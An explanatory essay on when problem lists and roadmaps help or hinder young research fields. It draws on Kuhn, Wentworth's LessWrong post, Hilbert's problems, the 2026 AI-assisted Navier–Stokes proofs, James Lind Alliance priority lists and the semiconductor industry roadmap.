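# When problem lists and roadmaps help or hinder a young research field

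## What problem lists and roadmaps do for a young field

Researchers who want to organise a field often start by publishing a list of open questions for others to answer, or a plan with technical targets and dates. Mathematicians, chip makers, doctors and conservation biologists have all done this. The practice appeals most in a young field, where newcomers cannot look up in a textbook which questions matter, which methods to use or what a good answer would look like. Such documents are also hardest to write well in a young field, because the people writing them lack the same guidance.

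### Lists, agendas and roadmaps

A problem list is a published set of open questions that its authors want a field to work on. The most famous is the one David Hilbert presented to mathematicians in 1900. A more ordinary example is *One hundred research questions in conservation physiology for generating actionable evidence* (2021), which covers how the bodies of animals and plants cope with a changing environment. It leaves readers to choose among the hundred questions without ranking them, because priorities differ from one region, ecosystem or species to the next, and it lists even the themes in alphabetical order.

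In a research agenda, a group explains which directions it thinks researchers should pursue and why. An agenda is often less specific than a problem list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, for years pursued an agenda called agent foundations. Its researchers wanted a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, and they wanted it before anyone built a very capable agent. Such an agenda commits a group to a direction and a style of work but leaves much open about which result would count as success.

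A roadmap sets out technical targets in order, usually with dates. Garcia and Bray (1997) describe how to make one in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, a manual for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Planners start from a need and turn it into system requirements, each with a performance target. They then work out which technologies might meet each target and how long each would take, and recommend which to develop. Garcia and Bray insist on starting from the need. If people want a car that goes further on a gallon, lightweight composite materials may be the answer, but planners who start with the composites may never notice a better solution. American semiconductor companies drew up the standard example through a committee process that led to a 1992 workshop. In *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, Garcia presents that process as a model for others.

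Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, wanted scientists to make roadmaps too. In *Science Roadmaps*, Galvin (1998) defined a roadmap more loosely, as an "extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry" by its leading minds. This definition leaves out what Garcia and Bray's method requires, a goal that planners can write down as a performance figure. A car maker has such a goal, but a science whose researchers are still arguing about its basic questions usually doesn't.

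### Kuhn's shared puzzles

The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of why some fields argue about basics and others do not. In 1958 Kuhn, who had trained as a physicist, began a year among social scientists and was struck by how often they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists seldom did, though Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers to such questions. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) attributes this difference to paradigms, which are scientific achievements that a whole community recognises and that supply it, for a time, with model problems and solutions. Kuhn called work that takes such an achievement for granted normal science, and compared it to solving puzzles.

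Kuhn compares research problems to puzzles, which he says must meet two requirements. First, a puzzle must have an assured solution. A jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes does not test skill, because it may not fit together at all. Second, a puzzle must have rules about what counts as solving it. A child who makes a pleasing picture from jigsaw pieces, perhaps one more original than the picture on the box, has not solved the jigsaw. Kuhn's scientific example is the motion of the moon, which eighteenth-century astronomers repeatedly failed to derive from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, which to Kuhn would have meant setting a new puzzle and leaving the old one unsolved. In 1750 one of them found how to make the original laws work.

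A problem does not have to be important to be a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, and important problems such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. Kuhn thought normal science moves fast partly because researchers stick to problems they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough. But he also thought a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that do not fit the puzzle form.

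Members of a pre-paradigmatic field do not yet share basic questions, methods and standards for a good answer. According to Kuhn's chapter on the route to normal science, every writer on optics before Newton felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. One school, which thought of electricity as a fluid, tried to bottle it and so arrived at the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked won over most of the other electricians, although his theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. The electricians only then stopped restating fundamentals and started building specialised equipment for narrow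 questions.

Franklin's achievement came first and the shared puzzles followed from it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to organise a young field by publishing a list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in the narrow sense of a model solution suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to attack them, and is the standard for judging the answers. An author with no such solution can still write down questions, but the assurance that they have answers, and the agreed standard for recognising one, have to come from somewhere else.

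Kuhn admitted that his division between the periods before and after a paradigm was "much too schematic", because each competing school already has something much like a paradigm of its own. So a problem list could work well inside one school, but the people who write it can easily mistake their school for the whole field.

### Four functions of an open problem

The AI researcher John Wentworth takes a more hopeful view of lists in *Open Problems Create Paradigms* (2020), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He gives Ruby, a member of the forum's team, at least equal credit for the model. Wentworth uses "open problems" broadly, to cover agendas, project proposals and challenges as well as lists, and says they all serve the same four functions.

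The first is to define a problem, which means stating it so that anyone who understands the statement can recognise a solution. Wentworth's test is to imagine showing a proposed solution to fifty researchers and asking each whether it solves the problem. If they would agree, the problem is well-posed. He guessed that they would probably disagree about embedded agency, the question of how to describe an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about.

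An open problem also comes with context: why a solution would be valuable, why it is hard to find, what it might look like and what others have already tried. LessWrong built a feature for posting open questions, hoping that full-time researchers would hand parts of their work to willing volunteers, but they did not. Ruby, commenting on the post from experience, put much of the blame on missing context, because a researcher might have to explain most of a current project before an outsider could say anything useful, and the outsider might need months of reading.

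Third, newcomers get a place to start. If the author explains which existing techniques apply and where they fall short, a reader knows what to learn and what to improve.

Lastly, problem lists and roadmaps make solving a problem a public achievement, because many people know in advance that it is important and difficult. According to Wentworth, importance and difficulty bring a solver status only once they are common knowledge.

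Wentworth warns that, under his model, a problem that is easy to explain reaches more people, so solving it earns more status, whether or not it is the problem most worth solving. Solving a valuable problem that takes a month to understand is unlikely to earn as much. He suggests a framework that lets outsiders see which problems are important, and when someone has solved one, without following the technical content, but he does not explain in the post how to build it. A commenter added that nobody earns status for writing an open problem, and that a researcher without a reputation can hardly get feedback on one. The people whose lists would attract attention are mostly too busy with their own research to write them.

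Wentworth predicted that someone could create a field from nothing this way, given good problems, good writing and enough reach. Ruby thought this made it sound too easy. Another commenter objected more sharply that paradigms come from solutions rather than problem statements, because whoever accepts a solution also takes on its concepts and methods. Even a solution may not be enough. The commenter thought that logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved, solved an important open problem outright but did not seem to be the kind of solution others could build on. Kuhn's example of the electricians supports the commenter. Wentworth's claim is still useful in a weaker form, since a good list can prepare researchers to recognise an achievement when one comes along and can bring in more people to look for it.

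### Why famous successes prove little

A list helps when a field makes more progress on what matters than it would have made without the list. It hinders when it draws effort to the wrong questions or crowds out alternatives worth trying. Researchers can work through every item on a list and still leave the people they meant to serve no better off. Research can also fail to match those people's priorities when there is no list. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) reported a mismatch between the treatment research that patients and clinicians want and the research that scientists do.

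Judging whether a problem list helped or harmed a field requires a comparison with the same field without a list, which we can't observe. People usually point to famous successes instead. Suppose there are two hundred young fields, half of which publish a list, and one in ten flourishes whether or not it has a list. A historian who collects flourishing fields with lists will find ten, and each will seem to show that lists work. The effect of a list is the chance of progress with one minus the chance without one. That difference is zero in this example, but the ten successes alone can't show it.

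Real lists do vanish in this way. The James Lind Alliance, a British body, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree a "Top 10" of research questions about a condition. It has supported more than two hundred such partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026). For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed twenty people who knew about twenty-five of these partnerships. The researchers knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 topics had ever been funded. Seven years after one partnership published its priorities on chronic Lyme disease, no UK research had addressed them. Roadmaps are just as numerous. The Institute for Manufacturing's *public domain roadmaps*, a Cambridge catalogue, covers fields from chemistry and nanotechnology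 to astronomy and aviation, but most people who can name a technology roadmap can name only the one for semiconductors.

Apparent successes raise a second difficulty, because good list-makers pick problems that are ready to be solved. A network of children's emergency doctors in the UK and Ireland published a list of research priorities in 2015 and built its research agenda on it. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities* (2026) reports that studies across many hospitals have since addressed most of the original priorities, and that the results have changed national guidelines. This obscure list seems to have worked, but the network that wrote it also led the research, and the paper acknowledges that the professionals involved may have had research agendas of their own. They may have listed work they were about to do anyway, so an outsider can't tell whether the list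 caused the progress or only predicted it.

An account of the 1900 congress described the discussion after Hilbert's talk as "desultory". The historian Jeremy Gray, in Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), credits the later fame of the problems partly to Hilbert's standing and that of Göttingen, then the leading mathematics department in the world. The same list from a less eminent author might have had no followers. John von Neumann, as eminent as anyone in his day, was invited to speak on unsolved problems at the 1954 congress and said it would be "absolutely foolish" to try to repeat Hilbert's feat. In the address, published as *Unsolved problems in mathematics* (von Neumann, 2001), he said that the future "can only be predicted ex post with any degree of reliability", and he kept to one area that he thought he knew.

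Individual cases can still help explain why researchers took up a particular problem, ignored it, or kept at it too long. The historical record sometimes contains the reasons, whereas counting successes is uninformative. Forgotten lists are as useful as celebrated ones for this purpose.

### AI safety and the four conditions

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Alignment is the part of it concerned with making AI systems pursue what they are meant to pursue, although authors define the word differently. Most people who describe the field, including its own members, call it pre-paradigmatic. Its members disagree about what form dangerous AI would take, which failures matter most and whether theory or experiment is the better starting point. Kuhn noted that fields such as medicine, which exist to meet an outside need, can acquire journals and professional societies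 before they have a paradigm. AI safety likewise has funders and institutes without one. It also has many problem lists, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is a well-known example. LessWrong's *open problems* page indexes others, including a 2012 proposal for a list of open problems in "Friendly AI", an older name for the subject, and an October 2025 post that collects lists of project ideas.

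Past cases suggest that four conditions determine whether problem lists and roadmaps help. The problems need a success criterion, a test by which people can recognise a solution. Kuhn's rules and Wentworth's fifty researchers both concern this condition. The target's meaning and the way it is measured must stay the same long enough for people to work towards it. The researchers and funders who must do the work also have to be willing to act on the list. The Lyme disease priorities made no progress in Britain because they lacked this buy-in. Finally, a list needs a revision mechanism, an agreed way to add, restate, demote or remove problems, because some of the original entries will be mistaken.

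## Stating problems so that a solution can be recognised

Under Wentworth's test, which imagines fifty researchers, whether a problem is well-posed depends partly on people, so careful writing alone cannot guarantee it. Loose wording leaves competent judges arguing, but exact wording can miss the question researchers care about. In 2026, mathematicians could agree that a proof met the terms of a famous question, but many still thought the question they cared about was open.

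### What Hilbert asked of a problem

David Hilbert began his 1900 address, *Mathematical Problems*, by discussing what makes a problem good. He admitted that it is "difficult and often impossible" to judge a problem's value in advance, because that depends on what science gains from it, but he still wanted problems to be clear. He cited an old French mathematician who had said that a theory is not complete until its author can explain it to the first person he meets in the street, and he demanded this clarity even more of a problem. He also wanted problems to be hard enough to tempt people, but not so hard that trying was pointless.

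Hilbert also held that a solver must be able to prove a solution correct in a finite number of steps, starting from exactly stated assumptions. He also accepted a proof that the task was impossible. For some two thousand years mathematicians had tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In the nineteenth century one of them proved that it can't be done, and Hilbert regarded that proof as a fully satisfactory solution, though not the one people had been looking for.

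Hilbert's tenth problem shows that a question can be stated precisely enough for a positive answer to be recognised, but not a negative one. It concerns equations in which only whole numbers count as solutions. For example, 3x + 5y = 1 has the solution x = 2, y = −1, but 3x + 6y = 1 has none, because the left side is always divisible by three and 1 is not. Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given equation of this kind has a solution.

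In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a process that could tell whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Mathematicians could have recognised such a process by checking that it always gave the right answer, but they had no way to recognise a proof that none exists. Such a proof has to cover every possible process, including those nobody has thought of, and no one had yet defined what a process was. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions of an algorithm in 1936, while working on a different question in logic. Turing also showed that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson then spent years working out how to encode questions about programs as equations of Hilbert's kind, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the argument in 1970. If Hilbert's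 process existed, people could use it to tell which programs stop, so it cannot exist.

The fourth problem never became that definite. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to construct and study the geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points, but he did not say how general or detailed a study would be enough. His student Georg Hamel gave an answer within a few years under certain assumptions, but some mathematicians still describe the problem as "too vague to have a solution", according to Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run*. The twenty-third problem is even vaguer, because no theorem could complete the task in its title, which is to further develop the methods of the calculus of variations (the mathematics of finding the curve or surface that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible).

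The Scientific American piece reports that several books and websites each drew the line between solved and unsolved Hilbert problems a little differently, so a count of the solved problems depends on the source used. The same piece points out that the calculus of variations, the subject of the twenty-third problem, has developed a great deal since 1900, in part because of Hilbert's challenge. That problem is really a small research agenda. It seems to have worked as one, and it looks like a failure only if it is judged by whether it has been solved.

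### The Navier–Stokes problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, published seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. With that much money at stake, no problem could be as open-ended as Hilbert's twenty-third, and the institute had an expert write an official description of each one. Its procedure for judging answers is similar to Wentworth's panel, but with the whole profession in place of the fifty researchers. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. As evidence of acceptance, the institute may consider independent researchers' publications, conferences and awards concerning the solution. The solution must also answer the official description,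 so a paper on a closely related question does not qualify.

One of the seven problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official description, and the institute's copy, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), starts from the equations themselves. In compact form they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0

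Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the parcel's acceleration on the left and the sum of friction, pressure and the outside force on the right. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth, with no jumps or kinks, must stay smooth for ever, or whether its speed could become infinite somewhere within a finite time, which they call blowup. Real fluids cannot do this, so blowup would mean that the equations stop describing them.

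Fefferman wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", so he asked for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | What a solver must prove | Where the fluid is | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smooth solutions always exist | All of three-dimensional space | None |
| B | Smooth solutions always exist | Space that repeats in every direction | None |
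| C | Smooth solutions can break down | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force that fades fast enough |
| D | Smooth solutions can break down | Space that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force that fades fast enough |

A proof of breakdown under a smooth outside force therefore counts as a solution. A and C could both be true, even though they look like opposite answers to one question. A fluid left to itself might always flow smoothly, while some smooth outside force could still make it blow up. In that case, a proof of either statement would meet the official terms. The opposite of A is blowup with no force. Proving that would also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth, but C also allows proofs that use a nonzero force.

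On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published one of those other proofs. According to its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours. In the flow they constructed, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms and spirals inward, and its core narrows faster than it shortens. The speed grows without limit while the total energy stays finite. This establishes statement C, and D follows from it.

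Fefferman's requirement that the force be smooth made C a serious problem, as the proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* shows. Any incompressible flow obeys the equations if the outside force is defined as whatever remains after the other terms are worked out. If any force were allowed, C would be easy, because a solver could pick a flow that blows up and define the force this way. Normally, though, the remainder blows up along with the flow. The agents' construction surrounds the vortex with small oscillating pulses whose combined effect cancels the part of the remainder that would become infinite, so the force stays smooth through the moment of blowup.

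In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Fefferman said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Two weeks after the announcement, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that other specialists were less satisfied. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agreed that the proof settled the Clay problem but said, "The most important problem is unsolved." Most groups had been looking for a flow that blows up through its own motion, whereas the proof uses an outside force. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy of building a special force, defended this approach, arguing that every fluid we know of is under some outside force. That is a fair defence of forces like gravity, but the force in the proof is nothing like gravity, and someone has to design it for the purpose.

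The flow obviously depends on the force in one respect, since the fluid starts at rest and would never move without it. Howlett reported that three mathematicians soon proved something stronger, that nobody could extend OpenAI's method to the case without a force. Howlett's description of the AI system as having found and exploited a loophole seems unfair, because OpenAI's staff had assigned versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The supposed loophole was in the published problem for anyone to use, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years working towards it.

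Fefferman's description does exclude walls, which could cause a similar complication. Mathematicians had earlier shown that a frictionless fluid can blow up inside a cylinder. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that with a boundary, the singularity may be due to the fluid's interaction with it, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Specialists who wanted no outside force had much the same reason. The official wording allows a force, but for twenty-six years this hardly mattered because nobody could prove any of the four statements.

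The answer they wanted came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved, with heavy use of AI, that solutions to the equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They computed an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own pattern at smaller scales, then rigorously proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Fluid specialists considered this a much bigger result than the one in September, but under the official wording it added little, because one proof of breakdown was already enough.

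The Clay Mathematics Institute had foreseen trouble like this. If a counterexample settles a problem only as worded, and the problem survives when restated, the institute can pay a small award and keep the main prize. But this clause covers only five of the seven problems. For Navier–Stokes and one other, a proof or disproof goes straight to the standard evaluation. That evaluation has hardly begun. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that the institute still listed the problem as "active" on 23 November.

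### Correct answers that teach little

Both proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. This makes correctness much easier to settle, but, as Quanta Magazine points out, people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. The wording of that statement is one of the few remaining places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

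Mathematicians also wanted a solution to improve their understanding, which no official description asked for. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who has worked on these equations, had just made a related point about Alpöge and Buckmaster's earlier results on simpler equations. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), he called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for the real aim of developing mathematical understanding. Tao wrote that the general strategy of the November proof without a force was broadly clear, but that someone still had to turn it into a properly written paper.

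For most of the twentieth century, list-makers in mathematics could ignore the distinction between solving a problem and understanding the solution, because a person who solved a famous problem nearly always understood the solution and could explain it. AI systems can now supply solutions without much understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute has responded by emphasising the part of its rules that requires general acceptance. According to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, the principles behind those rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) had already called the institute's process "deliberately unhurried" in September.

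Fefferman could have fixed the trouble over the force by making blowup without a force a separate statement and marking it as the main prize. It is harder to require that a solution improve understanding, because judges who would agree on whether a proof is valid would not agree on whether it had taught them enough. An author can at least explain why an answer would be worth having. Fefferman did this in the official description, where he wrote that standard methods looked inadequate and that mathematicians probably needed "some deep, new ideas", but the success criterion does not require such ideas.

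### Top 10 lists in medicine

Mathematicians can usually make a question exact, but doctors and patients start from complaints and hopes. The James Lind Alliance has a procedure for turning these into research questions. In each partnership, a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians surveys their peers about what they want research to answer. Someone then sorts the replies, merges those that overlap, rewrites them as questions and removes any that existing evidence already answers. A second survey shortens the list, and workshop participants agree on the final ten. The exact wording of a Top 10 question therefore often comes from the person who sorted the replies rather than the patient who raised the issue.

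In a dissertation summarised in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, Madeline Tatum tested whether the wording of a question is associated with better outcomes. She coded 525 Top 10 questions by features such as length. Funded research was under way or complete for 17% of them. Some kind of follow-up, which Tatum calls translational work, had happened for 45%, including the funded research and weaker outcomes such as a brief inviting researchers to propose a study.

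Questions that specified four things were more likely to lead to funded research. Clinical researchers call these elements PICO, for population, intervention, comparison and outcome: whom the study is about, what the researchers will do for them, what they will compare it with, and what they will measure. Suppose that a patient with arthritis writes, "How can people with bad knees stay active?" Hardly anyone would dispute that this matters, but one could publish a hundred studies on it without anyone being able to say that it was answered. A version with all four elements might be:

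> In adults over fifty with knee osteoarthritis, does a twelve-week supervised strength programme, compared with a leaflet of home exercises, increase the time they spend walking each week, measured six months later?

This study would pass Wentworth's test, or come close. A funder can estimate its cost, and two research teams that disagree about exercise could still agree beforehand on which results would count for or against the programme.

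Tatum's results are weaker evidence for writing questions this way than they may look. They are associations from a single dissertation. The four elements suit trials of treatments better than, say, questions about what causes a disease, and Tatum also found that questions about evaluating treatments were more likely to lead to funded research. Funders may simply prefer treatment trials, whose questions tend to take this form. Questions nearer the top of a list, and questions in some areas of medicine, were also more likely to lead to funded research. She tested many features, which usually produces a few associations by chance. The 17% figure has no comparison group. Interviews with people involved in the partnerships also show that wording is only one influence on what gets funded.

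Apart from the statistics, there is still reason to expect the precise version to do better. Someone has to turn "How can people with bad knees stay active?" into a study before anyone can fund it. If the list-makers have not done this, a research team must do it in its own time, and may decide to work on something else.

But the rewriting also leaves out most of what the patient might have meant. The patient asked about staying active, and the rewritten question is about strength training. Perhaps this person stayed indoors because there was no bench on the way to the shops, or for fear of falling on wet pavements, and no result from the trial would help with either. Once the exact question is on a published list, few readers will know what the original was.

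### Problems that people define by working on them

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, doubted that problems come with a definite structure. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) sets out what a fully well-structured problem would need, starting with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Hardly any real-world problem meets this requirement at the start. Simon thought that people supply most of the structure themselves as they prepare a problem for solving.

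One of his examples is an architect whose client wants a house. At first neither of them can write down a test that separates good designs from bad ones. The architect divides the job into parts, such as the layout, the structure and the heating, and defines each one only when starting work on it. The architect remembers requirements that nobody had mentioned, and each decision raises new ones. If they insisted on a complete specification before starting the design, they would have to invent most of it.

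In the same year Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, went further. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, they called problems of social policy "wicked", meaning slippery rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, no point at which the solver knows the work is finished, and no answer that is simply true or false. Poverty is one of their examples. Someone who traces it to a weak regional economy will try to bring in employers, while someone who traces it to a lack of skills will look to schools. Each way of stating the problem contains most of a solution, so agreeing on an exact statement at the outset would decide, without debate, the question people most needed to argue about.

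If they are right, asking a young field for well-posed problems could harm it. The people who write the list would have to choose definitions before anyone knew enough to choose well, and others would then work on the wrong questions. The history of Hilbert's tenth problem gives this worry some support. If Hilbert had tried to define "process" exactly in 1900, he would have had to base the definition on the kinds of calculation he knew. A proof that no process of those kinds worked would have answered the question as he worded it, but left open whether some other kind did. Because he left the word informal, later mathematicians could supply a better definition. Scientific American makes a similar case for the messier problems on Hilbert's list, some of which mattered most because they led mathematicians to work out the right questions.

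Rittel and Webber's argument only partly applies to research. They were writing about public projects such as motorways and welfare programmes, where every attempt changes people's lives and can't be undone. A research team that picks a poor question can usually pick another one the next year. Rittel and Webber's strongest claims also apply poorly to a field's smaller questions. Researchers may disagree about what it would mean to solve poverty, or to solve alignment in AI safety, and still agree on how to tell whether a particular method works on a particular task.

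Simon's account is more useful to someone writing a list, because it allows parts of a problem to become definite before the whole does. It suggests that a problem should be stated as precisely as the field's current understanding allows. Where researchers share the concepts they need, as mathematicians did for fluid flow, a vague entry wastes their time, and the author should state a test and then look for unwelcome ways of passing it. Where the central word still has no agreed meaning, an exact test is likely to be a guess. The author can still include the loose question, label it a direction rather than a problem, and list under it one or two narrower questions that researchers could settle now. A reader who finds the arthritis trial listed under the patient's own sentence can see that the trial answers only a small part of it, and might think of the bench.

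## Keeping a measurable target fixed long enough to plan by it

Mathematicians who took up the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000 could count on the equations staying the same however long the work took. But a company that designs machines for chip factories may need ten years to develop one, and whether anybody buys it depends on what chips look like by then. Between 1992 and 2016 the semiconductor industry dealt with this uncertainty by publishing and regularly revising a forecast of what chip making would require over the next fifteen years. The forecast relied on a single number, of a kind few other fields have, that described most of chip makers' progress and that they could predict.

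### How chip makers wrote their roadmap

During the 1980s American chip makers lost much of their market to Japanese competitors. In 1987 the US government agreed to pay half the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee looking for ways to speed up the technology brought together nearly a hundred people from chip makers, suppliers, universities and government. It asked them whether the country could make chips with features of 120 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH, report that the industry generally thought this possible but wondered whether it was worth the money. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) reports that industry leaders called for a programme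 like the one behind the Apollo moon landings, but it never came.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, took over the planning and put Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, in charge. In November 1992 about two hundred people met for three days in Texas. They worked in eleven groups on subjects such as lithography (printing circuit patterns with light), wiring and packaging. Each group had circulated a draft beforehand. The groups alternated between separate and joint sessions until they agreed, because the wiring group, for example, needed to know how fine a pattern the lithographers expected to print.

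This meeting listed what five successive generations of chips would need, up to 2007, whereas the 1991 meeting had aimed at one chip in one year. The participants also divided up the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon, allotting 35% to lithography and 25% to etching and layers of metal. A company developing a lithography machine therefore knew roughly what its customers could afford, as well as what the machine had to do.

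The association updated the roadmap in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the American roadmap became an international one. The title page of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (2003) lists trade associations from all five regions as joint sponsors.

### One number from which the others followed

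The industry's shared measure was feature size. Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, gives the definition that the industry adopted in 1994: half the distance from one line to the next in the most tightly packed layer of the chip, usually a layer of wiring. Spencer and Seidel reproduce the main targets from that year's roadmap, which included these:

| Year of first shipment | Feature size (nanometres) | Bits per memory chip | Processor transistors per square centimetre | Cost per transistor (thousandths of a cent) |
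|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 350 | 64 million | 4 million | 1 |
| 1998 | 250 | 256 million | 7 million | 0.5 |
| 2001 | 180 | 1 billion | 13 million | 0.2 |
| 2004 | 130 | 4 billion | 25 million | 0.1 |
| 2007 | 100 | 16 billion | 50 million | 0.05 |
| 2010 | 70 | 64 billion | 90 million | 0.02 |

Each feature size is roughly 0.7 times the one before. Because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a transistor that shrinks this much in both directions takes up about half the area, and twice as many fit in the same space. Memory chips had to hold four times as much each generation, so the other doubling had to come from larger chips and more compact memory cells.

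Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* describes a result, published by the engineer Robert Dennard in 1974, that tied most other quantities to feature size. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, it switches faster by that factor and uses the same power per unit of area. Anyone who knew the feature size for 2004 could therefore estimate the transistors' density, switching speed and required voltage.

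The committee behind the 1994 roadmap assumed, based on past growth rather than physics, that the complexity of chips would keep quadrupling every three years. According to Spencer and Seidel, many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how the growth would slow down, so the committee extended the trend.

The working groups then turned the main targets into detailed tables for each trade. According to Kyu, they coloured an entry white if manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did. People in the industry called the red entries the "red brick wall". How far away a target was also suggested who should pay for the work. The authors expected companies to fund their own work on the next two generations and to share the research on the two after that. For the fifth generation, where many needs had no known solution, they looked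 mainly to universities, government laboratories and consortia.

One such obstacle was a thin insulating layer inside each transistor. In *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, Gargini (2014) recalls that on the existing trend this layer would be 0.3 nanometres thick by 2005, a single layer of the material. A speaker from Texas Instruments described the difficulty at a 2001 symposium, summarised in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Intel had built an experimental transistor whose insulator was less than three atomic layers thick, and electrons leak straight through a layer that thin. A thicker layer of a different material could do the same electrical job, but nobody yet knew whether any such material was reliable enough. Universities worked on the problem, the Belgian research centre IMEC built prototypes,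 and the replacement was in production by 2007.

### Why suppliers needed a common date

A lithography machine is useless without a coating that responds to its particular light, masks that carry the pattern, and instruments that can measure the result, all of which different companies make. If the coating maker expects the new machine in 2001, it has no reason to finish the coating in 1998, and a machine that is ready in 1998 will sit unsold for three years. The machine's maker may foresee this and decide to go slowly too, so each company could have good reason to miss the earlier date even if it was able to meet it.

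A new generation of chips can start only when every necessary supplier is ready, so having more suppliers makes a delay more likely. If ten suppliers each have an independent 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all ten are on time is about 35% (0.9^10). A published date gives each supplier a reason to believe that the other nine are aiming for the same year, though it doesn't make anybody's engineering easier.

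Bill Martin, an engineer who had worked at several chip and design-software companies, wrote on the industry website 3D InCites that before 1992 each supplier planned its products around what its own customers asked for. Suppliers cared little about fitting in with one another, he wrote, and this limited what all of them could sell. The roadmap showed what each generation would require of everyone, but suppliers still decided how to design and price their products, and no one was assigned to meet the targets. American companies could discuss the roadmap together without much fear of prosecution for collusion, because Congress had given registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust law in the 1980s.

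Shared target dates help researchers much less when their results are useful on their own. A mathematician who proves a theorem three years earlier than anyone expected can publish it that week, without waiting for anyone else to finish a matching result.

### Did the roadmap make chips improve faster?

Chips did improve faster soon after roadmapping began. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, compares quality-adjusted chip prices before and after 1995. The price of the main type of memory chip fell by about 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 53% a year from 1995 to 1999. For microprocessors, the annual fall increased from 40% to 62%. Over the same period, the interval between chip generations shortened from three years to two. If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, that cost falls by about 21% a year with a three-year interval and 29% with a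 two-year one.

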